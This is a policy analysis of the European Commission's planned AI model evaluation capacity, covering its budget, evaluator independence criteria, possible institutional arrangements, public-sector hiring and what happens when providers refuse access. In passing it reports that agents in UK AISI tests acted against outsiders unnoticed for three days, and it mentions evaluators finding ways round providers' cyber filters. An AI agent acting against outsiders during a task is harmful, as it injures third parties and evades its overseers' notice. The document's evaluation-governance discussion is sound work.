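The Commission's description of the capacity includes no budget, no opening date and no list of who may apply. It does not specify whether the capacity would be a new organisation or a group of existing ones, or whether organisations from outside the EU may take part. No call seems to have opened by early December.

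If the call opened in March and gave applicants three months, the Commission would have about six months to choose a winner and sign an agreement. In the same period, the winner would have to recruit staff and build a secure test network. An organisation that already employed evaluators might manage this, but a new one almost certainly could not.

The budget will largely determine what the capacity can test. At about $850 for a run of a billion tokens, a hundred runs on each of 20 long tasks would cost $1.7 million for one model, and roughly $10 million for six models a year. Most tasks need far fewer tokens, so this is a high estimate. Fifty staff at an assumed cost of €150,000 each would add €7.5 million. A grant that covered only salaries would still clearly be too small, because the evaluators would then have to ask providers for free tokens, which the providers could limit.

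The Commission wants some of the expertise and equipment to "sit within the EU", but most of the leading evaluators work elsewhere. Admitting only EU organisations would exclude METR, the American non-profit evaluator, but if anyone could lead the project, the Commission might pay for expertise that stays in California. It could require a European organisation to lead and let it hire outsiders to train the first staff, while keeping the test networks and records in Europe. Depending on an American partner for more than that would be unwise, since another export restriction like the one in June could stop the partner from sharing what it knows about a model.

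### What the AI Office can already draw on

The AI Office began looking for outside help in 2025. It invited bids for technical assistance in a tender notice, the European Commission's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT*, which has six lots. Five of them cover one type of risk each:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- cyber offence
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation
- sociotechnical risks

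The sixth covers software, cloud support and methods for testing models that act as agents.

For each type of risk, the contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how harm could occur and which results should cause concern. They build new tests, fit existing public ones into the same framework, and write a standard procedure and report form. The Office can also order more complex work, such as uplift studies, which compare how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without a model's help. The contractors also brief the Office regularly on new models, incidents and testing methods. The mix of tasks varies by lot.

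These contractors work for the regulator, whereas the planned capacity would also work with providers. The contractors are natural candidates for the capacity, but the tests they build are supposed to be "private to the Commission". Suppose a company writes the Commission's secret cyber tests and then tests models for OpenAI. Even if it never reveals a question, its advice would tend to prepare OpenAI's models for the Commission's tests. The Commission could prevent this by barring the people who write its private tests from working for providers, at least while it still uses those tests.

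The AI Office also has a Network of Evaluators, in which research institutions, companies and public bodies work on better evaluation methods. The European Commission says that more than 70 organisations attended the December 2024 workshop that started the network. According to the Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), members are the people and organisations that agreed to join at that workshop or at another in April 2025. The Office can use the network to decide whom to invite to a meeting, but membership does not show that a member can safely handle an unreleased model.

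Some member states are building their own institutes. Germany's National Security Council announced in June that it would launch an AI Security Institute. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission wants the European capacity to build on this kind of national expertise, and that Virkkunen called in the autumn for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations. But a new German institute and a new European body would compete for the same small group of people.

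The two best-known institutes outside the EU are the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. AISI has no regulatory power, and companies have often let it test models before release. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose export-control chief cited it when Congress questioned the June restriction on Fable 5. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers had praised the model's safeguards. An institute inside a ministry cannot easily correct a wrong impression of its findings unless it has the right to publish them.

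Institutes from several countries compare their methods in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* describes a meeting in Seoul where the network continued to develop common practice. Common methods would help a European body check its results against those of others, but would not entitle it to see another country's confidential findings or the model tested.

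### The proposed standard for evaluators

Whoever wins the call will probably have to meet criteria that the AI Office is still writing. In the Action Plan, the Commission promised to propose criteria for the outside evaluators that providers use under the Code of Practice. The AI Office presented a proposal at an online workshop on 15 July, eight days after the plan appeared. Experts from 19 of the 20 organisations it had selected took part.

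The AI Office wants to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October. Evaluators should know the relevant field, have the skills to assess systemic risk, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

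Workshop participants seem to have broadly supported the proposal but disagreed or been unsure about details. The AI Office reports positive feedback along with "some questions, clarifications, and concerns". Participants suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. The Office's summary does not mention any point that they rejected. The Office describes its answers as current views that may change, so the criteria are not yet settled.

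*Expertise* covers both the subject being tested and the use of AI models, and one person rarely has both. A virologist may know where most beginners fail in the laboratory, but not how to get the best performance out of a model. Many AI engineers have the opposite problem. The AI Office should therefore score teams rather than individuals. It will also have to decide how much a track record counts, because a new European body would not have one. It could count the staff's work in earlier jobs, but confidentiality agreements cover much of it. The Office is now asking experts how to take such work into account.

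Financial independence is hard to define for evaluators because few companies make models with systemic risk. If an evaluator earns €3 million of its €5 million annual income from one provider, losing that provider would probably ruin it. The Office could cap the share of income that comes from any one provider, but an evaluator that worked equally for five providers would still get 20% of its income from each. Only evaluators that also had public or charitable money could meet a lower cap, which is an argument for funding the capacity from the EU budget.

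Evaluators may also have conflicts of interest that do not appear in an organisation's accounts, such as owning shares in the provider or hoping to work there next year. The AI Office has raised the possibility of rotating individual evaluators and of cooling-off periods, which would stop people from moving directly between evaluator and provider. Long cooling-off periods could discourage recruits, since young engineers may refuse a job that rules out the best-paid employers afterwards. Banning evaluators from testing a former employer's models for a year or two would do less harm to recruitment.

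Security requirements should depend on what the evaluator can see. In January 2027 the AI Office will hold another workshop, on embedded evaluations. In these evaluations, outside evaluators get access similar to an employee's for an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for that workshop asks whether they should see internal models, training data, monitoring systems and incident records, and be told in advance about new training methods. Anyone with all of this access could do a provider far more damage than an ordinary customer could. The Office would need to check the evaluator's computers as well as its experts' credentials, since even AISI did not notice for three days that agents in its tests were acting against outsiders.

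In the same call, the AI Office asks what embedded evaluators should be free to publish about the terms of their work, the access they received or were refused, their methods and their findings. A provider has good reason to keep an exploit or a training method secret, but much less reason to hide that it refused an evaluator's request. Readers need to know about such refusals before they can trust a reassuring result. The Office also asks whether reports should indicate what a provider has removed and whether the missing material affects the conclusions. Requiring both would add very little work.

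The criteria will not cover everyone who tests models in Europe. The European Commission left the rules for its Scientific Panel, and for the experts it may appoint to carry out its own inspections of models, out of the July workshop. An evaluator could therefore count as independent enough to test a model for its provider, but not to inspect the same model for the Commission a few months later. If the evaluation capacity works for every major provider, the Commission may find it hard to use any of the capacity's staff as inspectors.

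### Four possible arrangements

In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues discuss which organisations are best suited to write tests for AI models. They consider both the conflict of interest when companies assess their own models and the information and skills the work requires. These concerns are hard to reconcile because the people who know most about a model usually work for the company that sells it.

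The Commission's plan leaves room for several arrangements. The table compares the likely strengths of four of them.

| Arrangement | Independence | Pay and hiring | Speed | Access to secrets | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit inside the AI Office | Strong towards providers; exposed to political pressure in the Commission | EU pay scales and recruitment rules | Slow to hire; can start work without a new contract | Can demand a provider's secrets for a stated legal purpose | The Commission's powers under the AI Act |
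| Consortium with EU funding | Depends on its members' other customers | Members can set their own pay, within the grant's rules | Slow to set up; can be quick afterwards | What the provider agrees to share | None of its own |
| Network of national institutes | Strong towards foreign companies; weaker towards national ones | Differs by country | Slow if governments must agree on each test | May also get intelligence from its own government | None over general-purpose models under the AI Act |
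| Private evaluators paid by providers | Weakest, unless they have many sources of income | Market pay | Fast | What the contract allows | None |

Only a unit inside the AI Office could require a provider to give it access to a model. But that unit could not act as the independent evaluator that a provider needs under the Code, because the Office has to judge whether the evaluator did its job properly.

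A consortium might consist of a university, a research institute with large computers and a security company, which together would have skills that no single applicant has. It could also combine its members' conflicts of interest, if the security company sells services to Google and the university takes research money from Google. The Commission would need to check where each member's income comes from, and the consortium would need one director who can stop a dangerous test without calling a meeting.

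National institutes have an advantage in handling secrets. An intelligence service may tell its own government's institute which hospital systems a hostile state is attacking, but is unlikely to tell a consortium with a dozen members. But the institutes may be less strict with companies from their own country. Grimm writes that the French government intends to use Mistral's models. A French institute that found a serious fault in one would therefore embarrass its own government as well as the company. Another country's institute could test Mistral's models instead.

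Private evaluators can hire quickly, need no public money, and already have experience that a European body would take years to match. Their main weakness is that the provider chooses them, so an evaluator that asks for too much access or publishes too much risks losing future work to a less demanding competitor.

A consortium that includes national institutes looks like the best choice for Europe, as long as the AI Office keeps enough skilled staff to repeat some of the tests. Without them, the Office would have to trust the consortium's reports. Thurnherr and colleagues note that the line between developing and conducting an evaluation can be blurred. A team that built a test may be slow to admit it is poor, so a different consortium member should review the test before anyone relies on the results.

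### Hiring evaluators on public pay

Grimm considers pay, a clear mission and fast, flexible hiring the main things that attract AI experts to government. Grimm thinks AISI has recruited reasonably well because it can pay more than the British government usually does and can employ foreigners. Grimm's cautionary example is the AI Office, which has excellent people but has rigid pay scales, takes months to hire someone, and tries to recruit in proportion to the size of the member states.

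This assessment comes from one commentator, who gives no figures for unfilled posts or departures, but other evidence supports it. According to Uuk, The New York Times found that limits on staff and budget had hampered enforcement of the AI Act and that the AI Office was still building the technical knowledge it needed. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, said the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-changing field.

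Slow hiring is particularly harmful in this work. At the pace AISI measured, the cyber tasks that models can complete become about 2.4 times as long in six months. If recruitment takes that long, some of the tests described in the job advertisement will be out of date when the new evaluator starts.

Public bodies can't compete on salary alone. Grimm points out that Apple can pay security specialists hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and AI companies compete for many of the same people. But some experts will accept less money for work that they consider important and cannot do elsewhere, such as comparing unreleased models from several companies. They will not stay long if they spend most of their time waiting for access to those models.

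They will also want good tools. Grimm, citing private conversations, writes that Commission staff were still using GPT-4o in late 2025 and later moved to GPT-5.1. For confidential material, they had to use outdated Llama models on the Commission's own services. Such rules may be tolerable for drafting letters, but they would seriously disadvantage an evaluation team that needs AI to write test software and search thousands of records.

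Germany dealt with a similar problem by passing a special law that gave SPRIND, its agency for breakthrough innovation, more freedom in hiring and financing. Grimm recommends SPRIND as a model for the new institute. The EU could change the rules for its own staff, but this would be slow and would raise the question of why AI experts deserve better terms than, say, nuclear inspectors. An outside consortium would avoid the problem because its members would employ the evaluators.

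This is probably the best practical reason for using a call rather than expanding the AI Office. It holds only if the grant covers competitive salaries and lasts long enough for people to risk changing jobs. A two-year project would lose staff in its second year, when they started looking for their next contract. Distributing posts among countries in the way that Grimm criticises would also be a mistake, since testers' nationality does not affect how well they test a model's hacking skills. The exception is work with classified information, which national institutes could do with their own cleared staff.

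### Helping providers and informing their regulator

The European Commission writes in the Action Plan that the capacity "will support providers" in complying with the AI Act and the Code, and in the press release that it will "contribute to the regulatory function of the AI Office". Providers may reasonably wonder whether the capacity would advise them or report on them to the AI Office.

The two roles are compatible up to a point. A provider that wants to release a safe model and a regulator that wants to check it both need to know whether the filters work. Signatories of the Code already have to send the AI Office any available outside reports, so the arrangement would not be new in principle. Financial auditors are in a similar position, since the company they audit pays them but investors and regulators rely on their opinion.

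An auditor who helps a company design its accounts will be reluctant to find fault with them later, and the evaluation capacity could face the same conflict. If it found a way round a provider's cyber filter, helped design a new one and then tested it, it would be partly judging its own work. The capacity should be free to describe the fault in detail, but someone else should design the repair.

Providers could respond to the double role by sharing less. An engineer who suspects a weakness may not mention it to an evaluator whose notes could reach the AI Office. A provider might have a model tested privately first and invite the capacity to test it only once the result looked good. If an early test went badly, the provider could end the contract before the capacity had a final report to send to the Office.

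The capacity could prevent most of this with rules that providers know before they sign. It could register every evaluation with the AI Office at the start, so that there is a record of any that are abandoned. It could give the provider a fixed period to correct factual errors and then send the report directly to the Office. It would report serious and immediate dangers to both at once. In return, the Office could promise not to punish a provider merely because a test found a fault that the provider repaired before release. The Office could not promise more, because a provider that ignored a serious fault might have broken the law.

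Public funding would also help here, because if providers paid the capacity for each test, its staff would have to consider whether those providers would return. The Commission could instead pay for the evaluators' time and charge providers a standard fee that does not depend on the result.

The Commission would have a conflict of interest, however, because it would fund the capacity, write the criteria for evaluators and use the capacity's reports in enforcement. If the AI Office also graded the capacity, private competitors could suspect it of favouring a project the Commission had paid for. The Office has asked experts whether a regulator should grade embedded evaluators, so it has not settled who should grade them. A group of outside reviewers should grade the EU's own capacity. They could repeat a few of its evaluations each year and publish how often they reached the same result.

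### If a provider says no

Even a well-funded capacity with excellent staff would need models to test. The Code generally requires signatories to use independent evaluators, but they can choose which ones. Anthropic could satisfy the Code by using a qualified American evaluator, without ever working with the European capacity.

AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. Anthropic may have had a good safety reason to refuse after the incident in AISI's own tests, but an institute that relies on voluntary access has to accept a refusal whatever the reason. AISI is one of the world's most experienced government testers and still missed a release, so a new institute should expect to miss several.

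The Commission could use its own powers to inspect a model that a provider had withheld, and it could appoint outside experts to help. It would first have to consult the member states' representatives and state a legal purpose. Its authority over models that are not yet on the market is disputed, and the capacity's staff might be too close to the provider to qualify as experts. This route would normally be too slow for a test in the last week before release.

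The capacity can reduce its dependence on providers by starting with open-weight models, which it can study without anyone's permission. In its first month, it could download a model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, run it on European computers, fine-tune it and examine its internals. It would learn about models that European attackers and defenders can already use, and build the track record it needs before asking Anthropic or OpenAI for access to an unreleased model.
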